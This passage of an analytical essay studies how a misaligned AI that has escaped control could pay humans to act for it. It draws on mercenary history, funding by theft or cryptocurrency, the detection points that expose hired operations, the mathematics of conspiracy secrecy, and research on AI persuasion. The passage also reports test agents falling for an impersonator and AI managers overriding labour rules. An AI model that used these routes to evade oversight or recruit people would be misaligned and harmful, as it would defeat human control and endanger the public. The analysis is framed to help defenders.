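| East India Company's army, around 1803 | 150,000 to 260,000 | About £2 million a year in basic pay for 200,000 Indian soldiers | A royal charter, ports, territory and taxes |
| Colombians in Sudan, from 2024 | 300 to 2,000 | $11 million to $72 million a year in pay (estimate) | The RSF's territory and fighters, and reported support from the UAE, which denies it |

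In late 2022 the American government estimated that Wagner had about 50,000 people in Ukraine, of whom 40,000 were prisoners. Prigozhin could offer them a pardon if they survived six months at the front. The pardon cost the state no money and was very valuable to prisoners with years left to serve.

Wagner advertised wages of about 240,000 roubles a month to volunteers. At that wage, basic pay for 50,000 fighters would have cost 144 billion roubles a year, twice what Putin said the state had spent. Part of the difference is that Wagner began recruiting in prisons only in the summer of 2022, so it didn't have 50,000 fighters all year. But without the prisoners, it would have had to pay far more or manage with a much smaller force.

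The state supplied most of what the fighters needed. Wagner made extensive use of the Russian army's heavy equipment and aircraft, according to Euromaidan Press' *Putin acknowledges that Russian state fully funded Wagner Group “private military company”* (2023). Prigozhin's separate income also came largely from the government. Putin said that Prigozhin's company Concord had earned another 80 billion roubles, about $938 million, from selling food to the army in the same year, according to Meduza's *Putin says Wagner Group was ‘fully financed’ by Russian government* (2023).

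The United States hired more people than Wagner and for much longer. In March 2010 the Pentagon counted about 207,000 of its contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan, and contractors for the State Department and the aid agency USAID brought that year's total to more than 260,000. Most cooked, drove, built or repaired things, and a minority carried weapons.

Spread over ten years, $206 billion comes to about $1.7 billion a month. Even if all 260,000 people had worked the whole time, that would be $6,600 per person per month. The true average must have been higher, because the workforce was much smaller in most years. Some of the money went to building materials and grants, but it didn't pay for the soldiers who defended the bases or the aircraft that supplied them.

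The East India Company came closest to building an army out of business profits. English merchants founded it in 1600, and for most of its first 150 years it kept only small forces to guard its trading posts. In 1765, after it defeated local rulers, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. By 1803 its army was larger than those of many European states and had captured Delhi.

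The East India Company's Indian soldiers, known as sepoys, earned about seven rupees a month in basic pay. Paying 200,000 of them cost roughly 17 million rupees a year, or about £2 million, not counting officers, weapons or food. The company could afford this because its soldiers won territory, and taxes from that territory paid for more soldiers. In the formula, the money available (F) was therefore an income that grew with the number of people hired (N), rather than a fixed sum.

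A misaligned AI could expand in the same way if each person it hired brought in more than they cost, which in the earlier example means more than $7,500 a month. The company's history shows that such growth is possible, but the company needed a legal monopoly on English trade with Asia, loans from Indian bankers, and British army regiments fighting alongside its own troops. Even with this help, its debts grew so fast during the wars around 1803 that its directors turned against Richard Wellesley, the governor-general who had led the expansion, and he left India in 1805.

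### Where an AI's money might come from

An AI would need about $83 million a month to keep 11,000 people on its payroll. It could earn the money, receive it from supporters, steal it, or spend money that somebody had trusted it to manage.

The AI agents that have tried to earn money in public have made very little. Mona's takings in its first month or so at the Stockholm café wouldn't have paid for one person at $7,500, even with no other expenses. Cass, the agent that failed to buy the paperclips, had about two weeks and opened an online shop for novelty mugs without anyone showing it how. Its makers then told it they would erase its memory unless it sold a mug by nine the next morning. It emailed a newspaper's technology editor and London's Science Museum but sold nothing.

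These small experiments are weak evidence of what a more capable AI could earn by running many copies. AI companies already make billions of dollars by selling their models' work, and an AI that had escaped its makers' control might be able to sell the same kind of work for itself. To employ the 11,000 people, a million copies would each need to earn only $83 a month after computing costs. The difficulty would be finding enough customers and computers without anyone noticing.

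Supporters have already given an AI money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot built by the researcher Andy Ayrey. After the bot promoted a joke cryptocurrency created by someone else, the bot's holdings were worth more than $1 million on paper. That would be enough to hire 11 people for a year, if anyone could sell the coins without driving down their price. Ayrey controlled the wallet, so the bot couldn't have hired anyone without him.

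Theft has produced much larger sums. In February 2025 hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, the largest such theft on record. The FBI attributed it to North Korea. At $90,000 a person, that would pay about 16,700 people for a year.

A thief can't spend all of this freely, though. Two months after the theft, Bybit's chief executive said that investigators could still trace about 69% of the money, had lost track of 28%, and had frozen 4%. If the thieves could use only the money that investigators had lost track of, they would have about $410 million, enough to hire 4,600 people. The real figure is probably between that and the full sum, since some brokers will buy traceable coins at a discount. North Korea's hackers were experienced and had their government's protection, so the theft shows how much money is available to steal rather than how much an AI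 could steal by itself.

Anthropic tested part of that ability in 2025 by having AI models search 2,849 recently launched smart contracts for unknown flaws. The test used a simulated copy of the blockchain, so nobody lost money. The models found two flaws, which would have let a thief take $3,694. Running one of the models, GPT-5, on all the contracts cost $3,476, so the profit would have been just over $200. These models are now a year old, and current ones would probably find more.

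An AI also has to keep its money safe. In another part of the Cass experiment, Fry's team told the agent not to share anything sensitive with an engineer called George. Fry then pretended to be George and told the agent that its memory was about to disappear and that it could save itself only by telling her everything. Cass gave her its passwords and posted them on a public website. If a misaligned AI were as easy to fool, the people it hired could steal all its money, and it would have trouble reporting the theft to the police.

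### How many workers an AI would need

Whether a given sum is enough depends on how many people the AI needs. Ajeya Cotra and Lee disagree widely about how large an industrial workforce would have to be. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people, but she thinks thousands might eventually be enough if millions of robots did most of the physical work and humans handled the awkward remaining tasks.

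Timothy B. Lee thinks thousands of workers would be far too few, however good the robots were, largely because the work is spread across so many places. If a machine can do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be at that mine for the other 1%. The same is true of logging sites, telephone poles and the crawl spaces under buildings. One worker can't cover jobs in different countries, so the total stays high even when each job needs little human labour. He isn't sure whether the total would be millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

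He also doubts that a stage with only a thousand workers would last long. If an AI needed so few workers, it could use robots instead, even ones that broke down every week, and keep repairing or replacing them.

Rearranging the formula gives the cost of each estimate. The table uses the same $7,500 a month and compares the annual cost with the money stolen from Bybit.

| Workers | Cost per year | How long $1.5 billion would last |
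| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | $90 million | Nearly 17 years |
| 10,000 | $900 million | 20 months |
| 100,000 | $9 billion | 2 months |
| 1 million | $90 billion | 6 days |
| 10 million | $900 billion | 15 hours |

A single large theft could therefore pay a thousand workers for many years, but paying ten million would cost as much as running a large country's government. Cotra argues that once AI production needs only thousands or hundreds of people, an AI might manage with a small group of coerced or willing people. She wants researchers to map which jobs AI production depends on and track how the number of people needed changes over time.

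The costs in the table could easily be too low for advanced industry. The chipmaker TSMC employs more than 80,000 people and spent about $40 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, which is nearly $500,000 per employee. An AI that had to build its own chip factories would need a far higher k than one that took over existing ones.

But today's tens of millions of industrial workers are paid from sales of the electricity, metal and chips they produce, not out of a fixed fund. An AI that could trade normally wouldn't need to hire most of them, because it could buy power from the grid and computers from a supplier. It would need its own workforce only if people stopped selling to it, for example because they had discovered what it was doing, and it would then have lost its customers too.

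Money also can't quickly replace expertise. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing, with the machines and textbooks left behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories working again, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. An AI that had lost those workers couldn't replace them just by hiring the same number of other people.

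Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI systems on this kind of work, so the AIs may already have the knowledge by then. She adds that more capable systems might work out unfamiliar tasks by reading textbooks and learning from their mistakes. If she is right, an AI could direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces instead of finding rare specialists. That would greatly increase the number of people it could choose from, though it would still need someone on site at the mine in Chile.

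## Where hired operations are discovered

Every person a payer hires might talk, and other people handle the money, weapons and tickets that person needs. A detection point is a step at which someone able to stop or report an operation can see it. Most hired operations have six detection points: recruitment, payment, equipment, travel, the act itself and the aftermath.

Weak checks are more effective in combination. Suppose recruitment, payment, equipment and travel each have an independent 20% chance of exposing an operation. The operation then has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of remaining undiscovered until the act. An arson by someone who lives nearby needs no travel or special equipment, so its chance is 64%. This is one reason small local attacks are harder to prevent than attacks that require travel and special equipment.

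Six well-documented operations came to light at different points.

| Operation | Hired people | Where it first came to light | What stopped it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seychelles, 1981 | 54 | Travel | A customs search, then the army |
| Papua New Guinea, 1997 | Several dozen | Recruitment | The country's own army |
| Equatorial Guinea, 2004 | About 70, plus an advance party | Recruitment | Arrests during a stop in Zimbabwe |
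| Libya, 2019 | About 20 | Equipment | A refused helicopter sale |
| Venezuela, 2020 | About 60, many of them exiles | Recruitment and equipment | Security forces at the coast |
| Haiti, 2021 | More than 20 | The act | Police, after the president was dead |

### Recruitment

Anyone who receives an offer can report it, including those who turn it down. Experienced fighters also tend to know one another, so news of a large job spreads.

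In 2004 a group of mainly British financiers backed a plan to replace the president of Equatorial Guinea, a small oil producer in central Africa, with an exiled politician. Prosecutors alleged that companies linked to the plotters would get oil rights in return. Simon Mann, a former British special forces officer who had worked with Executive Outcomes in Angola, led the plot. He recruited heavily among veterans of the old South African army, many of whom lived in the same remote town.

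Nigel Morgan, a security consultant with close ties to South African intelligence, heard about the plan from people around Mann and passed the information on. South Africa warned Zimbabwe and Equatorial Guinea. On 7 March the Zimbabwean authorities arrested Mann and nearly 70 other men at Harare airport, where their aircraft had stopped to collect weapons. Equatorial Guinea arrested the advance party soon afterwards.

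Several countries have laws that let the police act at this stage. South Africa's 1998 law, passed partly with Executive Outcomes in mind, bans mercenary activity and requires official permission to give military help abroad. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, pleaded guilty under this law in 2005 to helping pay for an aircraft, and received a fine and a suspended sentence. The US Neutrality Act of 1794 makes it a crime to prepare a military expedition on American soil against a country at peace with the United States. States that join the 1989 United Nations convention on mercenaries must make it a crime to recruit, finance or train them, but none of the five permanent members of the Security Council has joined.

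Prosecutors often struggle to prove what a recruit knew. Many of the men arrested in Harare said they had expected to guard mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Their arrests stopped the coup, even though Zimbabwe later convicted most of them only of immigration offences.

Platforms also have a chance to notice an operation that recruits online, as the simple screening rules tested on RentAHuman's listings showed. The platforms' duties are much less clear than those of banks.

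### Payment

The Financial Action Task Force, a body that governments set up in 1989, sets international rules on money laundering that require banks to look for suspicious customers. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to these rules. A bank must identify each customer and check the identity against reliable documents. If the customer is a company, the bank must also find out who ultimately owns or controls it.

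A bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime or will finance terrorism must report it to a government office called a financial intelligence unit, and must not warn the customer. Since 2019 the rules have also covered cryptocurrency exchanges, although countries enforce them unevenly.

The authorities receive far more reports than they can investigate closely. American firms filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 financial year. If 50 of these concerned a hired attack, and a program flagged 90% of those but also 1% of the rest, investigators would get 45 useful reports among about 46,000 false alarms. They would need another clue, such as a name from an informer, to know which to read first.

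As far as is publicly known, no bank's report led to the discovery of any of the six operations. Paying a hired force can look like ordinary business, especially if a registered security company does the hiring. American prosecutors say a Florida lender gave a $175,000 line of credit, an amount many small firms borrow, to the company that recruited men for Haiti.

Identity checks may be more useful once an investigation has begun. After Mann's arrest, Equatorial Guinea went to court in Guernsey to obtain the bank records of companies linked to him, hoping to find out who had paid for the plot. Those records existed because the bank had to identify its customers. They could help identify a payer even though nobody had noticed the payments at the time.

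### Equipment

Governments control weapons more tightly than money. Companies generally need a licence to export weapons, and officials can ask for an end-user certificate, in which the buyer's government confirms who will use them. American law also requires permission to give military training to foreigners. A United Nations arms embargo obliges every member state to keep weapons from reaching the embargoed country or group.

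In 2019 Libya was under such an embargo while Khalifa Haftar, a commander from the country's east, was trying to capture the capital. Vittori's *Mercenaries and Money Laundering in Libya* describes an $80 million plan to supply him with helicopters, surveillance aircraft and a team to combine intelligence from different sources. The plan, which United Nations investigators called Project Opus, included a list of ten people to capture or kill.

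About 20 contractors reached Benghazi in June and waited for military helicopters from Jordan, but Jordanian officials doubted the paperwork and refused the sale. The organisers found other helicopters in South Africa, and Mail & Guardian reports that the investigators named several South African people and companies. Haftar was unhappy with the replacements. According to Middle East Eye's *'No indications' of withdrawal of Russian mercenaries from Libya, says UN report*, the operation broke down when the promised equipment did not appear, and the contractors had to leave at night. They crossed to Malta in two small boats. A second version of the plan also failed.

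The Jordanian officials could stop the sale without uncovering the plot, because they only had to ask for convincing papers and say no when they didn't get them. Daily Sabah's *US Blackwater, UAE firms tried to topple GNA in Libya* reports that United Nations investigators also identified the operation that June. The main source on what happened is the UN Panel of Experts on Libya's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The South China Morning Post reports that the experts accused Erik Prince, Blackwater's founder, of violating the embargo, and that he denied any wrongdoing.

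On 24 March 2020, Colombian police seized a shipment of weapons near Barranquilla meant for Operation Gideon, a plan to land in Venezuela by boat and overthrow President Nicolás Maduro. Its military organiser was Jordan Goudreau, a former American special forces soldier who ran a small security company called Silvercorp. He had signed an agreement with members of the Venezuelan opposition, but most of his men were deserters and exiles with their own reasons for fighting Maduro, so the force was only partly hired.

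Maduro later boasted that his security services "knew everything". He had reason to exaggerate, but Bellingcat's *The Venezuela/Silvercorp USA Saga Keeps Getting Weirder* (2020) found evidence that by the day of the seizure his government already expected an attack by sea. Venezuelan security forces had infiltrated the group, according to ABC News' *Feds arrest ex-US Green Beret in connection to failed 2020 raid*, and little of the expected money had arrived. The men in the Colombian camps were short of food and weapons.

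The men went ahead even though the Associated Press had revealed the plot hours before the boats left. According to the Miami Herald, they believed that Maduro didn't know exactly when and where they would land. They also expected Venezuelans to rise up and join them. Security forces killed at least six of the men and captured most of the others, including two former American soldiers.

Equipment also leaves records that last for years. American prosecutors charged Goudreau in 2024 with exporting weapons illegally. Their evidence includes sales records for silencers, night-vision devices and laser sights, and some of the serial numbers match items police seized in Colombia, according to ABC News' *DNA on weapons implicates ex-U.S. Green Beret in attempted Venezuelan coup*.

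### Travel

Customs officers can search a bag without knowing anything about its owner. In November 1981, one such search ended an attempt to overthrow President France-Albert René of Seychelles. The UN Security Council's *Report of the Security Council Commission of Inquiry* (1982) includes the Seychelles government's account.

Mike Hoare, a mercenary who had fought in Congo, flew in with 43 men posing as a beer-drinking club. All but two had passed through customs when officers found a gun in one of the bags. The men seized the airport and took about 70 hostages, but soldiers surrounded them. They escaped by hijacking an Air India plane to South Africa, leaving several members of their advance party behind. A South African court sentenced Hoare to ten years in prison.

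Lack of money had made the plan easier to discover. Hoare had asked for $5 million, but the organisers raised only about $300,000, so his men had to carry their weapons through the airport themselves. Seychellois exiles had also promised his men the support of 400 local fighters, but no such force existed.

People in mercenary circles in London, Paris, Johannesburg and Durban had heard about the recruitment beforehand. South Africa was in the best position to stop the operation because most of the men came from there, but its Truth and Reconciliation Commission found that senior South African intelligence officers had organised it. Forty-three of the 54 participants were serving or reserve soldiers, or had belonged to Rhodesian units. Some of the reservists claimed that the South African army had sent them call-up papers. A government that helps the payer cannot be counted on to report the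 recruits, and in this case officials at the destination detected the operation.

### The act and its aftermath

A hired force usually needs local people to guide, supply or fight alongside it, and those people can turn against it. In January 1997 the government of Papua New Guinea hired Sandline International, a British company run by the former army officer Tim Spicer, to help defeat rebels on the island of Bougainville, which has a large copper mine. The contract was worth $36 million. It was legal, but the prime minister, Julius Chan, hadn't told the public about it. The journalist Mary-Louise O'Callaghan revealed it in February.

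The army was supposed to work with Sandline, so its commander, Jerry Singirok, knew who the contractors were and where to find them. In mid-March his soldiers detained Spicer and the other contractors, and Singirok demanded that Chan resign. Protesters supported Singirok, and Chan stepped aside before the end of the month. Sandline's men left the country without fighting on Bougainville. An arbitration tribunal later ruled that Papua New Guinea still owed the company the unpaid half of the fee.

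In the early hours of 7 July 2021, a hired group that included more than 20 Colombian former soldiers entered the home of Haiti's president, Jovenel Moïse. They pretended to be on an American anti-drug operation, and gunmen shot him dead. His guards put up little resistance, and investigators later arrested several of them.

The earlier detection points had all failed. A Florida company had recruited the Colombians openly as security guards, and many said they thought they were going to protect someone or help with an arrest. They had entered Haiti from the Dominican Republic weeks earlier. An American later admitted helping to export bulletproof vests for the group under a false description, so the paperwork gave officials no reason to stop the shipment.

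The men had no working escape plan. Police surrounded many of them within hours, killed three and arrested most of the others over the next few days. Eleven had broken into the grounds of Taiwan's embassy, and local residents caught two more hiding in bushes. The hired men did not take power, and neither did the Florida-based pastor whom the plotters had first meant to install as president.

Investigators then traced the men back to the people who had hired them. Colombian police found that the Florida company had bought 19 of the plane tickets with its credit card. American prosecutors charged people with conspiring to kill or kidnap Moïse and with violating the Neutrality Act, and by 2024 five men had received life sentences in Miami. Police have also caught many of Europe's hired saboteurs after their attacks, but far fewer of the people who ordered the attacks.

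Arrests after the act can deter future recruits, but they don't protect the victim. A payer who wants only a single killing needs secrecy only until it is done, but a coup requires the hired people to survive discovery and keep what they have taken.

### Bob Denard's coups in the Comoros

The French mercenary Bob Denard did this more than once in the Comoros, a group of islands between Mozambique and Madagascar. He first arrived in September 1975, a month after Ali Soilih had overthrown President Ahmed Abdallah, and helped Soilih capture Abdallah. In May 1978, having changed sides, Denard landed at night with about 50 men, overthrew Soilih and brought Abdallah back from exile. Soilih died in custody about two weeks later.

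Denard and his men then trained and led the presidential guard for 11 years, with South African funding for much of that time. He was in the room when Abdallah was shot dead in November 1989, though a French court later acquitted him of murder. France sent troops the next month and made him leave. He returned in September 1995 with about 30 men and captured the new president, but several hundred French soldiers landed within a week and he surrendered.

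The Comoros was a poor country with a small army and almost no means of watching its coast. In 1978 President Soilih was deeply unpopular, Abdallah had money and supporters, and France didn't intervene. In 1995 Denard again took the government by surprise, but this time France intervened. A secret landing was enough to capture a president, but holding power depended on how stronger states reacted once the coup was public.

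Even Denard failed in Benin in January 1977, when his attempt to seize power lasted only a few hours. His men left a box of papers at the airport, which helped investigators identify them and work out how they had planned the attack.

### Successes that nobody records

Six exposed operations and a few successful coups can't establish a success rate, because they are the cases that became famous. Suppose that 10 of 40 hired operations are exposed and fail. The other 30 succeed, but outsiders learn about only five of them. The public record then contains 15 operations, two thirds of them failures, although three quarters of all attempts succeeded.

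This bias probably matters less for coups than for smaller jobs. A successful coup changes who runs a country, so people will notice it even if they never learn who paid. A warehouse fire can look like an accident, and a hidden server site that works as intended gives nobody a reason to investigate. Some failures also go unrecorded, since a plot that collapses for lack of money may leave no trace.

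Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, applies this objection to conspiracies generally. He argues that nobody can calculate what share of them fail, because nobody can count those that are still secret. Intelligence agencies run covert operations all the time, and most of the details do not come out. Exposed plots can't establish a general failure rate, but they can still show defenders which checks have worked.

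### The arithmetic of secrecy

Secrets become harder to keep as more people share them for longer. Suppose each person has a chance p of exposing the plan in any month, by talking or by making a mistake, and each behaves independently. Then N people will keep it secret for m months with probability

(1 − p)^(N·m)

If each person has a 0.5% chance of exposing a secret in any given month, five people have a 95% chance of keeping it for two months, while 70 people have only a 35% chance of keeping it for three.

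| People and time | p = 0.1% a month | p = 0.5% | p = 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 people, 2 months | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 70 people, 3 months | 81% | 35% | 1% |
| 20 people, 12 months | 79% | 30% | Under 1% |
| 300 people, 12 months | 3% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

A small staff at a hidden site therefore runs about the same risk of discovery in a year as a force of 70 does in three months. If a refused licence or a broken-down aircraft delays the 70 people by another three months, their chance of staying secret drops from 35% to 12%. Mann's group had abandoned a first attempt in February 2004, which gave the authorities more time to act on what they had heard.

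The results depend heavily on p, which nobody has measured for hired operations. We can estimate it roughly by assuming that an exposed plot had an even chance of being discovered by the time it was. For a plot that involved 70 people and was exposed after three months, this gives p = 0.33%. The true figure could be lower because the calculation uses a plot known to have failed.

### Grimes's model

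In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes used the same method to test popular conspiracy theories. He estimated p from three American scandals that insiders had exposed: the National Security Agency (NSA) mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic science.

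| Scandal | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSA surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

He gives the probability of exposure after t years as

L = 1 − e^(−t·(1 − (1 − p)^N))

At the lowest estimate of each person's yearly chance of exposing a secret, about 2,500 people could keep one for five years with a 5% risk of exposure, but only about 125 could keep one for a century at the same risk. A faked moon landing that involved all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have a 95% chance of being exposed within 3.7 years.

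For small groups, this formula gives nearly the same answers as the simpler one, but for very large groups it underestimates the chance of exposure. It uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the average number of leaks per year. That average therefore can't exceed one, so even the largest plot has at most a 63% chance of exposure in its first year. The simpler formula gives a moon-landing hoax a 95% chance of exposure within about 1.8 years, half the time Grimes calculated.

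In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) found a different error. When members die or leave, Grimes's curves for the chance of exposure eventually fall, even though an exposed secret can't become secret again. Grimes acknowledged the problem, which doesn't affect his results for groups of constant size. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, avoids it by adding up the risk over time.

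His estimates of p are a poor guide to hired operations. A risk of 0.5% a month is almost 6% a year, more than 200 times his highest estimate. At his highest estimate, 70 people would have a better than 99% chance of keeping a three-month plot secret, which is hard to reconcile with how soon Mann's plot leaked.

The main reason is that Grimes counted everyone who worked for an institution, including people who knew nothing about the secret. He did this deliberately to get a low p, so that his test would favour the conspirators. If he had counted only the FBI's 28 hair analysts instead of 500 people, p would have been about 18 times higher. This matters less when he applies the figure to another large institution, because he again counts the whole staff, but it matters a great deal for a small plot in which everyone knows the plan.

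### What the critics add

Hagen's other objections are more useful for thinking about hired people. One is that unwitting helpers have little to reveal. If only 10 of the 70 people in the example know the plan, the chance of secrecy over three months rises from 35% to 86%. But the other 60 can still attract attention by complaining about missing wages, mentioning an odd job to a friend or getting stopped at a border. An investigator may understand what they saw better than they do.

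People in the same group also don't leak independently. They share leaders, habits and friends, so some groups are much more disciplined than others. Suppose each member has a 0.1% chance of leaking per month in half of all plots, and a 2% chance in the other half. A defender who applied the average, 1.05%, to every plot would expect 70 people to keep a secret for three months only 11% of the time. The actual figure would be 41%, because the disciplined half usually succeed. Defenders who rely on an average will therefore be too confident about catching the most capable groups.

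Hagen also argues that the Tuskegee study was unethical from its start in 1932, so Grimes should have counted 40 years of secrecy instead of 25. This change lowers the estimate of p by a little over a third. A secret shared by hundreds of thousands of people would still be unlikely to last, but the change shows how much the estimates depend on judgement.

This kind of argument mostly doesn't apply to small plots. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, points out that it doesn't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs to add members. Hagen adds that many plots need only brief or imperfect secrecy to succeed. The plot against Moïse became public almost at once, but he was already dead. Defenders therefore can't expect someone to talk in time to stop the single harmful acts described earlier.

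A leak is also useless if nobody acts on it. Hagen shows that one leak was not enough to expose a conspiracy even in Grimes's own examples, although Grimes assumes that it is. In 2006, a telephone technician named Mark Klein publicly described the NSA's access to his company's network, seven years before Snowden produced documents that officials couldn't dismiss. Peter Buxtun raised concerns about the Tuskegee study for years before he exposed it.

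The same thing happened with two of the coup plots. The British government received a report about the plan for Equatorial Guinea in late January 2004, as its foreign secretary later confirmed, but didn't warn the country. Leaders of Venezuela's opposition knew about Goudreau's force but thought it was unlikely to succeed, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by The Hindu. Officials receive many false or exaggerated reports of coups, so ignoring one isn't always careless.

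The formula can account for this by multiplying p by the share of leaks that lead someone to act. If that share is one in five, a p of 0.5% becomes 0.1%, and 70 people have an 81% chance of going three months undiscovered instead of 35%. If people acted on two leaks in five, that chance would fall to 66%, even if no more people came forward.

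## What changes when the payer is an AI

Most of the frictions described so far come from the hired people, who would behave much the same whoever paid them. An AI could watch them more closely and argue better than most human payers, but it would have no legal standing and could not use physical force itself.

### Watching the work

Better supervision lets a payer get honest work with less pay at stake. In the earlier example of the night guard, catching every slacker instead of one in twenty would cut the pay that must be at stake from $12,000 to $600. An AI could sometimes check everything, which few human payers can afford to do.

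In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 people to write captions for 20 pictures each, with bonuses for the best. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67, plus a day's programming. Three graduate students did the same job for $6,480. That is about $1.56 a caption for the students and less than a third of a cent for the AI.

However, people who knew that ChatGPT would judge them wrote longer captions in less time. Relative to their length, the captions got lower grades from both the students and the AI. The use of outside tools, such as chatbots, roughly doubled. Checking by AI may therefore increase output without improving its quality.

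A caption is also easy for software to check, unlike a repaired generator. Warehouses use software to track their workers' pace, but *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025) describes human managers on site as "context probers", who look into the circumstances behind the data. An AI without managers on site would have to rely on cameras and on what the workers told it.

It would also have to act on what it saw. The two AI managers run by Andon Labs, Luna in San Francisco and Mona in Stockholm, approved all 26 requests for leave that they received, according to Huxiu's *好想让AI 来取代我的老板，立刻，马上* (2026), a Chinese account of the experiment. One of these approvals closed the shop for a day. Mona offered a barista more than she or he had asked for, and Luna let an employee work every day for a month, until the researchers stepped in because this would have broken local labour law. Luna's staff arrived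 late 27 times without receiving a formal warning. (Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, mentions repeated warnings, which were presumably informal.)

This leniency probably comes from training that rewards AI systems for being agreeable, so a misaligned AI might not share it. But if workers discovered that an AI payer accepted every excuse, they would have little reason to work hard, even if it watched them with many cameras.

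An AI manager can also change how workers deal with one another. Workers in *From Tool to Agent* (2026) tended to assume that an AI manager's decisions were correct, and some talked less with human managers and colleagues. That might help a hidden payer, because workers who rarely talk are less likely to compare what they know about an odd job. It would help less if the payer needed an armed force, whose members have to rely on one another under fire.

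### Many copies with one plan

An AI that runs as many copies could do its own planning, which would reduce the number of people who know enough to expose it. The 70-person plot described earlier was much more likely to stay secret if only ten people knew the plan. If copies of the AI replaced those ten, no human would need to know the whole plan.

Copies of an AI don't necessarily act together, though. Many of the OpenAI agents that shared a message board never joined the attack on Hugging Face. Copies also share weaknesses, so a trick that fools one may fool all of them, which would be unlikely with seventy human plotters. Cass, an AI agent, gave its passwords to someone posing as an engineer, and every copy of it might have done the same.

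### Persuading people to take the job

A persuasive recruiter can make up for a weak offer. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) pooled earlier experiments and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between AI systems and humans. Results varied with the model, the topic and the form of the conversation.

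Newer models have since proved more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, asked people in Britain to rate a political position from 0 to 100, discuss it by text, and rate it again. AI systems moved them about 14 points further than a neutral chat did, compared with about 8 points for elite debaters, including four world champions, and about 7 for professional canvassers. In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years collecting for the charity.

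Speed seems to explain most of the advantage. The AI replied almost instantly with about 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did only as well as debaters they had coached. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

Nobody has tested whether an AI can persuade people to trust an anonymous payer. If the same shifts applied to someone who saw a 30% chance of getting paid for the risky job described earlier, the canvasser would raise that estimate to 37% and the AI would raise it to 44%. The lowest pay the person would accept would then fall from $23,300 to $18,900 with the canvasser, or to $15,900 with the AI. But when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk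 from about 13 points to 2. Persuasion would therefore be more useful for filling a one-night job than for keeping guards at a site all year.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models urged people to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, conversations lasting about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The effect was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and the approaches that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures.

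More demanding requests had much less effect. Participants in the first experiment could raise money by clicking on a screen up to 100 times, and a conversation with the AI added only about two clicks. That result was not statistically significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded. Arson or guard duty is far more demanding than a hundred clicks. The participants in both sets of experiments were also paid to take part, whereas someone who gets a strange job offer from an unknown account can delete it.

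### Would people obey an AI?

Experiments on dishonesty give some idea of whether people will do something wrong because an AI suggests it. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had about 1,800 people roll a die in private and report the result, and paid them more for higher numbers. Most first read advice written by either a person or GPT-J, an early language model. Advice to lie increased lying, while advice to be honest had no effect. The AI's advice influenced people as much as the human's, even when they knew an AI had written it.

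Advice can give people an excuse for something they already want to do, whereas an order puts them under someone's authority. People seem less willing to accept that authority from an AI. Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023), in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, found this consistently in four experiments with 1,701 people. The first experiment suggested that this was partly because people saw the AI as having less of a mind.

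*Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) reports that people also follow moral advice less often when it comes from an AI supervisor than from a human one, because they worry less about what the AI thinks of them. An AI payer might therefore easily encourage people to cheat others but struggle to stop them from cheating it.

In *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, most participants who wanted to stop practising a task continued when a robot coach asked them to, although more continued when the coach was human. Military cadets were no more obedient to the robot than civilians were.

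An AI that explains itself may have more influence. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. They report that when a supposed AI, actually a set of recordings, gave reasons for its answers, it swayed people about as much as a human majority did. However, they measured how far people's answers were from those of a control group that faced no pressure, and treated a smaller distance as more conformity. That seems backwards, so the result deserves little weight unless someone repeats it.

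Some people refuse dishonest instructions even when they would be paid to follow them. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people earned money for following written instructions on how to report die rolls. About half of those told to cheat as much as possible refused. The payments were tiny, and larger ones would presumably have persuaded some of them to cheat, but more people would presumably refuse to commit a more serious crime.

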